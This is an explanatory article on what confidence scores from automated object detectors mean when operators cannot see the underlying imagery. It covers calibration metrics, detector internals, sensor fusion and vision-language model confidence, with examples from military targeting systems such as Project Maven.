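# Confidence scores on automated object detections when operators cannot see the underlying data

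## What a confidence score is, and why an operator may be unable to check it

An operator looking at a map sees a marker appear on a road outside a village, with the text "vehicle, 0.87" beside it. Earlier, a drone or a satellite recorded an image and a program searched it for objects. The operator cannot open that image and has to decide whether to act on the position, the word and the number alone.

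The program is an object detector, which searches photographs, video, radar and other sensor records (the underlying data) for things such as military equipment, ships or pedestrians. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues, 2020) describes a modern detector as taking in an image and producing a class label such as "vehicle", a confidence score, and a bounding box, which is a rectangle given by its centre, width and height. A map usually shows the box as a point. The score normally lies between 0 and 1 but need not behave like a probability, although most people will read 0.87 as "87% sure".

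### Counting right and wrong detections

Testers can call a detection correct only if they know what was really there. This knowledge, called the ground truth, must come from outside the detector, for example from a person who labelled the image by hand or visited the site. Testers also need a rule for matching the detector's box to the true box, because the two rarely align perfectly. A common rule divides the area the boxes share by the total area they cover, counting the overlap once. If this fraction exceeds a set value, such as 0.5, and the label matches, the detection counts as correct.

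Suppose a detector examines 1,000 places, 100 of which really hold a vehicle, and hides everything that it scores below 0.5. The counts (invented for illustration) might look like this:

| | Vehicle there | No vehicle there | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported, score 0.5 or more | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Not reported | 28 | 882 | 910 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of examined places that contain the real object, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Precision is the share of reported detections that are correct, here 72 of 90, or 80%. Recall is the share of real vehicles that the detector finds, here 72 of 100, or 72%. The threshold is the cut-off score, here 0.5, and whoever sets it trades precision against recall. At a threshold of 0.8, the same detector might report only 50 places, 47 of them correctly, which raises precision to 94% and lowers recall to 47%. Commercial products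 have such cut-offs too. The satellite company Planet says in *How do I interpret the score surfaced in object-detection-based Analytic Feeds?* that its scores range from 0.3 to 1, so weaker detections presumably never reach a customer.

The operator sees only the top row of the table. The 28 missed vehicles have no marker and no score, so Küppers and colleagues judge a detector's scores against its precision, not its recall. Even good scores give the operator no information about parts of the map without markers.

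### Three questions behind one number

The score in "Vehicle, 0.87" indicates, at most, whether there is an object at that spot and whether "vehicle" is the right word for it. It doesn't indicate whether acting on the detection is justified, although it can seem to.

Confidence that an object is a vessel can differ from confidence in its class. Planet's *Technical Specification* for its ship-detection products lists a separate score for each. In the sample values, the vessel score is 0.718 and the class score, for the label "Tanker", is 0.996. A buyer who saw only the 0.996 would think the detection was nearly certain, when there is real doubt whether the object is a vessel. An operator who sees a single score may not know which of these doubts it reflects.

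Whether to act on a detection is a separate question from whether its label is correct. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a strike in Barisha, Syria, during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Software from Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for automated analysis of imagery, detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, who said that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. On either account there was a vehicle on the road, so the label was correct, but a score of 0.99 would have been no better a reason to fire at it than a score of 0.6.

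Coarse labels widen this gap. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Maven, recalled in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* that the military wanted to tell men, women and children apart, but Microsoft at one early stage found this too hard and settled for two categories, people and vehicles. Manson stresses that the algorithms have improved since. Still, a detector could correctly label every person as "person" without indicating whether any of them may be attacked under the laws of war.

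### Calibration belongs to a group of detections

A score deserves to be read as a probability if it is calibrated: of all the detections scored 0.8, about 80% are correct, and the same agreement holds at every other value. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, wrote this condition down for programs that assign a class to a whole input. For detections it becomes

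P(correct | score = s) = s, for every s from 0 to 1.

The left-hand side is the probability that a detection is correct, given that its score is s. Guo and colleagues note that no practical system meets the condition perfectly, so what matters for a real detector is the size of the gap between score and probability. The table allows a rough check. If that detector is calibrated, the scores of its 90 reported detections should average about 0.80, the same as its precision. If they average 0.92, the detector is overconfident. The gap can be much larger. An experimental US Air Force target recogniser appeared to succeed 90% of the time but actually succeeded closer to 25% of the time, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

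Calibration differs from discrimination, which is how well the scores separate correct detections from wrong ones. A detector that gave all 90 detections a score of 0.80 would be perfectly calibrated on them, but its scores would not help an operator decide which to look at first. A detector that gave every correct detection 0.60 and every wrong one 0.55 would separate them perfectly but be poorly calibrated, because the detections scored 0.60 would always be correct and those scored 0.55 would always be wrong.

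Nobody can judge calibration from a single detection, because the object on the road either is a vehicle or isn't. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, gives the example of a score of 0.7. In a single case, the score is off by 0.3 if the classification is correct and by 0.7 if it is wrong, but across ten such cases with seven correct, it matches the proportion correct exactly. Learning whether the operator's detection was a lorry or a haystack therefore doesn't show whether 0.87 was a good score.

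A success rate for a group of detections is hard to apply to a single marker. Suppose a detector gives 1,000 detections a score of 0.87 and 870 are correct, so it is calibrated at that value. Of these detections, 800 lie on open ground, where 760 are correct, and 200 lie in villages, where 110 are correct. Detections in villages are then correct 55% of the time, but the screen still shows 0.87. Such variation is plausible, since Küppers and colleagues found that one detector's calibration error grew towards the edges of the image. The operator could keep narrowing the group, to villages at dusk or villages at dusk in winter, and get a new figure each time.

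Philosophers call this the reference class problem. One case belongs to many groups, and each group suggests a different probability for it. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024), which concerns risk scores for people, argues that those who read a calibrated score as an individual's probability merely assume they have tested the right group. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) notes that data can be used to measure averages over large enough groups, but not individual probabilities. There is a long-standing dispute over whether a single event has a probability of its own, and *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) distinguishes "groupist" from "individualist" understandings of probability. In practice, an operator does not need to settle that dispute. It would help to have the record for the narrowest well-tested group that the marker falls into, which a score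 of 0.87 alone does not provide.

### Why the underlying data may be out of reach

An operator who could open the image might not need the score much. Several quite different obstacles can prevent that.

Some operators never receive the image. Planet, for instance, sells a basic vessel feed with scores but no imagery. Planet's *Analytics Overview* describes links from results to their source images, so a customer without the images may simply not have bought access to them. In other cases the owner withholds the image to protect a sensor, a source or the privacy of the people in it. Manson says that the United States passed "points of interest" to Ukrainian forces after Russia's 2022 invasion, and that in one case the Ukrainians hit a missile launcher 18 minutes after the tip. An ally who is allowed to have the image may still get it too late, because releasing intelligence to allies is slow.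 *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the process notoriously bureaucratic.

Operators can also lose sight of an image when software merges sources. Maven Smart System, the map-based platform that Palantir builds for the Pentagon, drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command in 2024, according to a count by Manson that CSIS reports. Manson likens the result to Google Earth with white dots. A dot could combine a radar return, an intercepted signal and a frame of video, in which case no single image would confirm it. Maven does not always present this problem, though, as CSIS also describes detections that appear in yellow boxes on live drone or satellite video, with people responsible for validating the labels.

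Even when the image is available, limited time and the volume of imagery can keep an operator from checking it. Planet warns that detections can take over a minute to load in its review tool, which is acceptable for cleaning up a dataset but too slow for someone with seconds to decide. The chief technology officer of the satellite firm Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the firm's imagery.

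Finally, the operator may be able to see the data but not interpret it. Radar images, which a computer builds from echoes, can look like grey speckle to anyone without training. Even drone video takes practice. Experienced screeners can tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a grocery basket, according to Manson, but the evidence is sometimes only three pixels.

### Checking one detection and checking the detector

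These obstacles all concern a single detection. If nobody has tested the detector, or the operator cannot see the test results, that is a separate problem and needs a different remedy.

An operator who cannot see the image may still have test results. These might show that, over open ground in daylight, 86 of every 100 detections scored between 0.85 and 0.90 were correct. Such results are useful, but the operator cannot tell from them whether a particular detection is correct. To find out, the operator would need to cross-check it with a second sensor, a patrol, or a colleague who has permission to open the image.

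An operator who has the image but not the test results can judge this marker, if they can read the image. They still don't know how far to trust the next thousand markers or how many vehicles the detector missed. Finding out would take many more images and the ground truth for each. Whoever ran the tests can fix this by disclosing the results and the conditions the tests covered. An operator with neither the image nor the test results can't tell what the score means.

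The need to keep images secret does not by itself justify withholding a detector's test results. A summary of its precision by score and terrain can leave out locations and faces. The summary could still expose a weakness, since an adversary who learns that the detector fails at dusk will move then. That risk justifies restricting who reads the summary, but hardly justifies keeping it from the operator who acts on the scores.

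### Whether a score is worth having without the image

In *Military AI* (2026), the independent researcher Burak Oktenli describes a command-center operator who has seconds to decide on an engagement recommendation with a confidence score of 87%. People often defer to such a number. Oktenli argues that if they cannot interpret it, the system has in effect made the decision, even though the record shows that a human did. Oktenli does not think better training will solve this, because the score is meaningful under the conditions in which the system was validated and almost meaningless outside them, and the operator sees the same 87% in both cases. Oktenli recommends that the display never show a "naked number" without the validated range and whether the present case falls inside it. When the case falls outside, the system's authority to act should shrink automatically.

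Just Security's *The Machine Got it Wrong?*, which summarises a report for the International Committee of the Red Cross, goes further and calls for military users to understand the uncertainties, assumptions and biases in each output. For example, a rule that marks any fast aircraft heading towards a base as a threat will also mark airliners, and an operator who sees only the red cursor cannot allow for that. In September 2026, witnesses told the US Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

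However, someone who hears that there is a 70% chance of rain is right to take an umbrella without seeing a satellite picture or the forecasting code, because such forecasts have a good record. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) defends a general version of this idea, called computational reliabilism, which holds that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it gives true outputs most of the time. Durán is arguing against the demand to see inside the algorithm, not the demand to see its input, but the reasoning extends naturally to a missing image. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) concludes more cautiously that a reliable process gives its user defeasible reasons to act, meaning reasons that further evidence can overturn.

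Under reliabilism, a system's reliability has to rest on sound scientific practice and outside scrutiny as well as on test performance. Durán discusses a 2016 neural network that sorted identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal" and scored about 0.95 on a standard measure of how well it told the two groups apart. Durán denies that this score justifies believing anyone a criminal, because facial traits are no basis for that belief. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025), however, considers a doctor who, under reliabilism, should defer to a system with a better record, and concludes that the theory is insufficient as it stands.

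Oktenli grants that a score within validated conditions "means something real", and no reliabilist would defend a score from an untested detector, so the two camps disagree less than they seem to. They still disagree about what an operator can be expected to know and do in the moment. The weather comparison makes detector scores seem easier to check than they are, because everyone finds out the next day whether it rained. The vehicle outside the village may drive off, or a missile may destroy it, before anyone establishes what it was. Its driver may also have thrown a camouflage net over it, and tests on uncovered vehicles would not have measured how a net affects the score.

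## How a detector produces the number

The 0.87 on the operator's map is the result of a series of calculations, and designers could have built almost every step differently. Some steps happen inside the detector, and others in the software that follows objects through video, combines sensor data and draws the marker.

### From pixels to a score

A digital image is a grid of numbers recording the brightness and colour of each pixel. The detector passes this grid through a neural network, a long series of simple calculations whose settings come from training on labelled examples. For each region that might hold an object, the network outputs one raw number per class, called a logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and a higher one means the region looks more like the training examples of that class.

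Suppose a region gets logits of 4 for truck, 2 for bus and 1 for car. One common way to turn these into numbers between 0 and 1 is the softmax function:

softmax(zᵢ) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

Here zᵢ is the logit for class i, K is the number of classes, and exp(z) is the constant e (about 2.718) raised to the power z. For logits of 4, 2 and 1 the exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7. Dividing each by that total gives 0.84 for truck, 0.11 for bus and 0.04 for car.

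Many detectors use the sigmoid function instead, which takes one logit at a time:

sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

With a sigmoid, the same three logits give 0.98, 0.88 and 0.73. These scores don't have to sum to 1, because the sigmoid treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. This suits labels that can both be true, such as "vehicle" and "truck". A network trained with a sigmoid would learn somewhat different logits from one trained with softmax, but nothing in the training makes the two networks' scores agree.

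The screen normally shows only the highest-scoring class, so an operator who reads "truck, 0.84" cannot see whether the second-highest was a bus or a rocket launcher.

### Why numbers that sum to 1 are not chances of being right

Softmax divides a total of 1 among the classes on its list, whatever the region contains. If the designers had left "bus" off the list, the same image of the truck would score 0.95 instead of 0.84. Even a region that contains a haystack gets scores for truck, bus and car that add up to 1.

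Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 0, −2 and −3 give the same scores of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 as logits of 4, 2 and 1, although the region now looks much less like any of the three classes. The sigmoid would lower the truck's score from 0.98 to 0.50. Many designers therefore add a background class. Adding a background logit of 3 to the logits of 4, 2 and 1 lowers the truck's softmax score from 0.84 to 0.64. This helps if the background in the training images resembles what the detector processes later, but an unfamiliar object can still get a high score.

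Training also pushes scores towards the extremes. A common training rule penalises the network by the negative logarithm of the score it gave the correct class. If the region really holds a truck, the penalty for a score of 0.84 is 0.17. Doubling all the logits, to 8, 4 and 2, raises the score to 0.98 and cuts the penalty to 0.02, although the network is no better at recognising trucks. If the region really holds a bus, doubling raises the penalty from 2.2 to 4.0, so in principle the rule discourages false confidence. But a large network can learn to label nearly all of its training images correctly. After that, larger logits are the easiest way to reduce the penalty, and the network still produces them on new images, where it does make mistakes. Gilg, Teepe and colleagues (2023), in *Do We Still Need Non-Maximum Suppression?*, note that detectors' scores tend to cluster near 0 and 1. Developers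 can undo some of this after training with temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one fitted number.

### Objectness and presence

A detector also has to work out where objects are and how many there are, so it scores many candidate boxes, most of which contain nothing of interest. Some detectors give each box an objectness score, which estimates whether it holds any object, and multiply this by the class score. YOLO-E works this way, according to *User Prompting Strategies and Prompt Enhancement Methods for Open-Set Object Detection* (2026). An objectness score of 0.70 and a class score of 0.98 give 0.69, and so do an objectness score of 0.98 and a class score of 0.70. In the first case the doubt is mostly about whether the box holds an object, and in the second it is mostly about what the object is. Planet's ship feed keeps the two scores separate, but an operator who sees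 only the multiplied score can't tell these cases apart.

SAM 3, a Meta model that finds whatever a short phrase names, computes a "presence" score for each image, which estimates whether the named thing appears anywhere in it (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025, *SAM 3*). The model multiplies each candidate's own score by the presence score to get the final score, so a low presence score can eliminate every detection at once.

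Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026), in *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects*, measured how often this happens. On a set of photographs of transparent objects, SAM 3 produced at least one detection scoring 0.5 or more on 93% of the images when prompted with "glass", but on only 1% when prompted with "see-through object". Another part of the same network outlined the glass almost equally well for both phrases. On a set of images of hidden animals, the prompt "camouflaged object" produced a detection above that threshold on only 2%. When they fixed the presence score at 1 and changed nothing else, the overlap between SAM 3's detections and the true regions rose from 0.01 to 0.47, which shows that the network had located many of the animals but the presence score had suppressed the detections. *Training-Free Generalized Few-Shot Segmentation through Open-Vocabulary Semantic Arbitration* (2026) reports another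 effect of wording, in which SAM 3 returned nothing on any tested image when "a photo of a" came before the class name.

### Overlap and duplicate boxes

To train a detector, developers must mark which candidate boxes are correct. They usually do this by measuring each box's overlap with a hand-drawn box, using intersection over union (IoU), the same measure testers use. If the threshold is 0.5, a box with an IoU of 0.51 counts as a truck and one with 0.49 counts as background, though the two look nearly the same.

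Some designs include how well the box fits the object in the score. *RiO-DETRv2* (2026) passes an estimate of that fit into the final class confidence, and *CLSC DETR* (2026) mixes the class score and the box's geometry using adjustable weights. A middling score can then mean "certainly a truck, but loosely boxed", but an operator who sees the box as a point on a map would take it for doubt about whether the object is a truck. Calibration error also depends on how much a box must overlap the true one to count as correct, even when the scores stay the same. In *Confidence Calibration for Object Detection and Segmentation*, Küppers, Haselhoff and colleagues (2022) found that one detector's calibration error grew from 18% to 30% when they raised the required overlap from 0.5 to 0.75.

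Detectors also tend to report one object several times. Gilg and colleagues attribute this to training, where developers usually match many candidate boxes to each true object because objects are rare compared with empty background. Most detectors remove the duplicates by non-maximum suppression (NMS). The program keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box of that class whose overlap with it reaches a set limit, and repeats this with the remaining boxes.

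Two trucks parked close together can look like duplicate detections of one truck. Suppose they score 0.90 and 0.80 and their boxes overlap by 0.6. NMS deletes the second truck's box if the limit is 0.5 but keeps it at 0.80 if the limit is 0.7. A variant, soft-NMS, lowers the score instead of deleting the box, multiplying it by exp(−IoU²/σ), where σ is a number the designer picks. With σ at 0.2, the best-performing value in tests by Gilg and colleagues, the same truck in the same image falls from 0.80 to 0.13.

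NMS also discards a useful clue. *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (2025) treats a cluster of confident boxes in one place as a sign that the detection is reliable. After NMS, a truck with forty candidate boxes looks the same as a truck with only one.

### The cut-off, and why detectors disagree

Finally, the detector hides every detection that scores below its threshold. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) notes that evaluations commonly set this threshold at values such as 0.3 or 0.5, but a value that suits one detector can hide nearly all of another's detections. *WasteBench* (2026), a test of rubbish detection, applied a threshold of 0.25 to a detector called YOLOE, which had not been trained on that task. Most of YOLOE's scores fell below the threshold, so it missed most of the rubbish, though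 the detections it did report were usually right.

*Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out that object detectors do not compute the probability that a region is empty. Developers therefore have no score to display for the empty parts of the map.

Soon and Hsieh (2026), in *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture*, show how far real detectors can differ. They ran three detectors that search for whatever the user types, and whose scores reflect how closely a region matches the text. All three searched for the same objects in the same everyday photographs. The average scores were:

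| Detector | Small objects | Large objects |
|---|---|---|
| GroundingDINO | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| OWL-ViT | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| YOLO-World | 0.15 | 0.62 |

At a cut-off of 0.3, the map would show a typical large object detected by GroundingDINO or YOLO-World, but not one detected by OWL-ViT. It would not show a typical small object detected by any of the three. Soon and Hsieh explain that a region with few pixels gives a noisier average, which matches the text less closely even when the box is right. They describe boxes that were correctly placed around small objects but scored 0.08, 0.11 and 0.09. Lowering the cut-off to keep such boxes also lets in many false detections of large objects. This matters for drone and satellite images, in which a vehicle may cover very few pixels.

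The wording of the user's search phrase also changed the score. When Soon and Hsieh kept the image and the box fixed but made the phrase vaguer, for example from "a dog" to "an object", GroundingDINO's average score fell from 0.40 to 0.19. An operator who receives only the marker may not know what phrase the user typed.

### Many video frames, one number

A video camera records many frames a second, so the software has to reduce a series of scores to one. Suppose an object scores 0.9 as a vehicle in three frames and then 0.3 in two. The average is 0.66, the maximum is 0.9 and the latest value is 0.3. None of these numbers shows that the score fell. It may have fallen because a vehicle drove behind a tree, or because the camera got a better view of something that was never a vehicle.

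Taking the maximum score across frames tends to give longer videos higher scores. If a bush has a 5% chance of scoring above 0.8 in any one frame, and the frames are independent, it has a 79% chance of doing so at least once in 30 frames. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, which lowers that chance, but it also means that a bush that looks like a vehicle in one frame will probably look like one in the next 29. Thirty high scores may therefore be little more evidence than one. *Zephyron* (2026), a design for a solar-assisted survey robot, therefore proposes counting each encounter with an object as a single event.

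SAM 3's video software counts how often recent detections matched an object it is following, and drops the object if matches are too rare. This removes brief false detections, but not a haystack that looks like a truck in every frame. Other software applies cut-offs that operators don't see on screen. In *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026), a detection that scores below 0.2 still appears in the results but cannot serve as evidence for its neighbours, though it can take its speed and direction from higher-scoring ones.

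### Merging sensors

Two sensors that both report a truck should usually give more confidence than one. Probability theory has an exact rule for this, most easily written in odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

merged odds = (odds from sensor A × odds from sensor B) / base-rate odds

A score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. If half of all candidates are real trucks, the base-rate odds are 1, and two scores of 0.8 give merged odds of 16 to 1, or a score of 0.94. If only 10% are real, the same two scores give 144 to 1, or 0.993, because raising 10% to 80% takes stronger evidence than raising 50% to 80%. Software that leaves out the base rate will get the wrong answer even if both sensors are excellent.

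The rule requires the incoming scores to be real probabilities. *Multimodal Object Detection via Probabilistic Ensembling* (2021), which merges detections from colour and thermal cameras, states this assumption. Its two in-house detectors, trained the same way, produced comparable scores. A third detector came from another group that had not published its code, and its scores had to be rescaled and shifted before they could be merged. *Detect2Rank* (2014) had noted that detectors trained separately may produce incompatible scores.

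The rule also requires the sensors to make their mistakes independently. Two detectors that read the same photograph do not, and a decoy with a warm engine could fool both a colour camera and a thermal camera. In the extreme case, both sensors are wrong on exactly the same objects, so the second adds no information and the correct merged score is still 0.80. But with a base rate of one half, the formula gives 0.94. Out of 100 such markers, the operator would expect 6 to be wrong, but 20 would be. A third copy of the same evidence would raise the displayed score to 0.98, and 20 would still be wrong.

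Some systems use simpler rules, which give different results. Suppose two detectors each score an object 0.9 and a third reports nothing. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) describes averaging the scores with the missing one counted as zero, which gives 0.60, and also mentions keeping only the highest score, which gives 0.90. Ignoring the third detector and applying the odds formula to the other two, again with a base rate of one half, gives 0.99. The right treatment depends on why the third detector reported nothing. It may have examined the place and found nothing, or a cloud may have blocked its view. Once the system merges the scores, the operator cannot tell which happened or how many sources contributed to the marker.

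### Rounding and colour

Rounding 0.874 to 0.87 is harmless, but rounding matters more near the top of the scale. A display that rounds to whole percentages shows a calibrated score of 0.996 as 100%, which implies no mistakes instead of one in 250.

Colour bands remove far more information, and the operator cannot recover the original score from the colour. If a map paints everything from 0.80 upwards green, detections that are wrong one time in five look the same as detections that are wrong one time in a hundred. Scores of 0.79 and 0.80 get different colours, though they barely differ.

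A test of the detector alone does not cover these later steps. Even if detections scored 0.8 were correct 80% of the time in that test, a displayed 0.8 that came from averaging six frames and merging two cameras may be correct at a different rate. Someone would have to test the whole chain, up to the number on the screen, to find out.

### Confidence from vision-language models

Vision-language models take in images and produce text. When a user asks one to find a truck, it can write the coordinates of a box one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It does not have to produce a confidence score. The vision-language models in *WasteBench* returned boxes without scores, so its testers could not rank the boxes from most to least certain. Giving every box the same score of 1.0 would have made the ranking arbitrary.

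One way to get a confidence score for a box is to average the probabilities the model gave to the box's coordinate tokens. The model computes these probabilities before it writes each token, by applying softmax to the logits for all the tokens it could write next. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this method on six models in *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection*. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen correct box gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Averaging token probabilities gave only 0.61 to 0.67.

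A plausible reason is that these probabilities measure how likely each digit is. A model may assign similar probabilities to 412 and 413, which makes no practical difference, or a very high probability to the coordinates of the wrong truck. Of the boxes that missed their target almost entirely, 73% lay on another labelled object. Cui and colleagues got better results by estimating a box from the model's internal state just before it started writing and comparing it with the box the model wrote. When they sent the most suspicious fifth of answers for review, coordinate probabilities caught 31% of the wrong-object boxes, compared with 20% for random selection. An error detector that included the new comparison caught 61%, but it needs access to the model's internals, which a customer may not have.

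The other way is to ask the model for a percentage. The model generates the reply "80%" as it does any other text, and *ConfTuner* (2025) notes that developers do not normally train language models to make such statements accurate. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, gave a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, 100 food photographs to identify, in their original form and with 18 kinds and degrees of damage. Its average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90, and was still 0.87 on very dark images, where only 22% of its answers were correct. Token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones far better than stated confidence did on clear images (0.92 against 0.49), but not on very dark ones. Ferdous tested only two small models and used one wording of the request for each, so larger models or other wordings might do better.

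Token probabilities do not always separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated percentages do. In *Instinct vs. Reflection*, Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on multiple-choice questions about images. On a general test, GPT-4o's token probabilities scored 0.91 and its stated percentages 0.70. On a harder test, the smaller InternVL2.5-4B scored 0.32 with token probabilities, which is worse than guessing, and 0.78 with stated percentages. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the way researchers measure confidence can change which method looks better, even for identical answers. When a model left out its percentage, Dang and colleagues entered 50. Display software that needs a number in every field might do the same, and an operator would not know that the number was a placeholder.

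The two methods can be combined. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes letting a model begin a confidence score with "0." and then reading the probability of every digit that could come next. Suppose the model gives 9 a probability of 60% and 5 a probability of 40%. It would most likely write 0.9, but the weighted average is 0.79 if each digit is counted as the middle of its range (0.95 and 0.55). *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that users rely on what the model writes, and says testers should specify which kind of confidence they measured.

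Developers have also started to train models to report where an answer is uncertain. *SAVOR* (2026) trains a model to attach a confidence to the whole answer and to each phrase that refers to something in the image. *VL-Calibration* (2026) asks the model for one confidence in its perception of the image and another in its reasoning, then combines them with a harmonic mean, an average that stays closer to the lower value. If the model reports 0.5 for perception and 0.9 for reasoning, the combined score is 0.64, but an operator who cannot open the image would learn more from the 0.5 for perception.

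## How calibration is measured and corrected

To find out what a score of 0.95 means, testers collect many detections with about that score, establish the ground truth for each, and count how many were correct. They repeat this for scores across the whole scale. They can use the same counts to correct the scores.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Suppose testers check 100 detections (invented, like the earlier table) that have only three different scores:

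| Score | Detections | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 40 | 22 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 30 | 24 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

A reliability diagram plots these rows as points, with the score on the horizontal axis and the share correct on the vertical axis. The points of a perfectly calibrated detector lie on the diagonal. Here all three lie below it, which means the detector is overconfident, and the gap widens as the score rises. An operator who sees "0.95" should read it as 0.80, because one such marker in five is wrong, rather than one in twenty.

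Real scores take many more values, so testers sort them into ranges called bins, often ten to twenty of them, and plot the average of each. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share correct in bin b − average score in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of detections in bin b, N is the total, and Σ is the sum over all bins. For the table, this gives 0.40 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.15 = 0.095, so the scores are off by 9.5 percentage points on average. ECE has no sign, so a detector whose scores were too low by the same amounts would also get 0.095.

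An operator who acts only on the highest scores faces a gap of 0.15, which the average understates. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests that risk-averse users look at the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin. This measure is unstable, however, because one bin with few detections can set its value.

ECE became popular after Guo and colleagues used it in 2017 to show that the image classifiers of the time were overconfident. According to Lane, researchers have proposed about ten new calibration metrics a year since then, and there are now at least 82. Many are attempts to fix faults in ECE.

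### Adapting the measure to detectors

A classifier gives one answer per image, so testers can measure its accuracy, the share of all its answers that are right. A detector's accuracy would have to include every place where it correctly reported nothing, and nobody can say how many non-objects an empty image contains. Küppers and colleagues therefore replaced accuracy with precision and called the result the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE):

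D-ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |precision in bin b − average score in bin b|

The table of 100 detections already uses precision, so its D-ECE is also 0.095. Küppers and colleagues sorted detections by the position, width and height of their boxes as well, to find out where in the image the scores are wrong. This requires a lot of data, because five bins for each of five properties make 3,125 bins, many of them nearly empty. They ignored bins with fewer than eight detections, and Lane objects that this discards a significant part of the data.

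The choice of overlap threshold matters most for tiny objects. If a person covers 4 by 4 pixels and the detector's box is one pixel too far right and one too low, the overlap is 9 ÷ 23, or 0.39, so the detection counts as wrong at the usual threshold of 0.5. For a vehicle of 100 by 100 pixels, the same error leaves an overlap of 0.96. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), which studies tiny people in infrared drone images, argues that overlap is a poor test of correctness at this size and replaces it with a measure of distance between boxes. An operator who sees only a point on a map would probably call both detections correct.

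Other researchers want the score to reflect how well the box fits. The localisation-aware ECE (LaECE) compares the score with precision multiplied by average overlap. *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, 2024) uses LaECE₀, under which the ideal score is the overlap itself. In its example, two boxes overlap real cars by 0.74 and 0.48. A detector minimises D-ECE with a threshold of 0.5 by scoring these boxes 1 and 0, but minimises LaECE₀ by scoring them 0.74 and 0.48.

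A detector can't satisfy both D-ECE and LaECE. When Kuzucu and colleagues adjusted the scores of the D-DETR detector to lower its D-ECE, that error fell from 12.8% to 0.9%, but its LaECE rose from 13.2% to 16.3%. A supplier who describes a detector as "calibrated" could therefore mean that 74% of detections scored 0.74 are correct, or that their boxes overlap the true ones by 74% on average. The operator with a map needs the first, and should ask the supplier which one they mean.

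### Missed objects and crowds of low scores

Neither D-ECE nor LaECE accounts for objects the detector missed, because missed objects have no score. Conde, Lopes and Premebida (2023), in *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection*, consider this a serious gap in safety-related uses. They propose a variant of D-ECE that treats each missed object as a false detection with a score of 1. When they added missed objects to a test, D-ECE did not change, while their own measures got worse. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* warns that better-calibrated scores do not guarantee any particular miss rate.

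However, a calibration measure that includes misses also rises when the detector overlooks vehicles elsewhere, so an operator cannot use it to learn what a score of 0.95 means. D-ECE and recall, reported side by side, seem more useful to that operator than one combined figure.

Turning the scores into a probability that a place is empty is also difficult. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* tried this with two detectors. A correction fitted to regions of one size cut the expected calibration error (ECE) for "this region is empty" from 0.99 to 0.002, but on regions of other sizes the error was about as high as without any correction.

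Low-scoring boxes can also hide miscalibration. A detector may produce hundreds of candidates with scores near zero, nearly all of them wrong, as their scores suggest. Suppose testers add 900 boxes scored 0.02 to the table, and 9 of them are correct. The gap for these boxes is only 0.01, and ECE falls from 0.095 to about 0.019. Boxes scored 0.95 are still correct only 80% of the time, and the operator would never see the extra boxes. Soon and Hsieh report an average gap of 0.384 between score and precision for small objects, but an ECE of only 0.102 for the same detections. A large number of low-scoring boxes would explain such a difference if the average gap weights every part of the score scale equally.

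Testers usually deal with this by ignoring detections below some cut-off, but the choice of cut-off can change which detector looks best. Kuzucu and colleagues compared five detectors, and RS R-CNN had the worst D-ECE with a cut-off of 0.3 and the best with 0.7. For an operator, the relevant cut-off is the one in the software that draws the map.

### What a good average can hide

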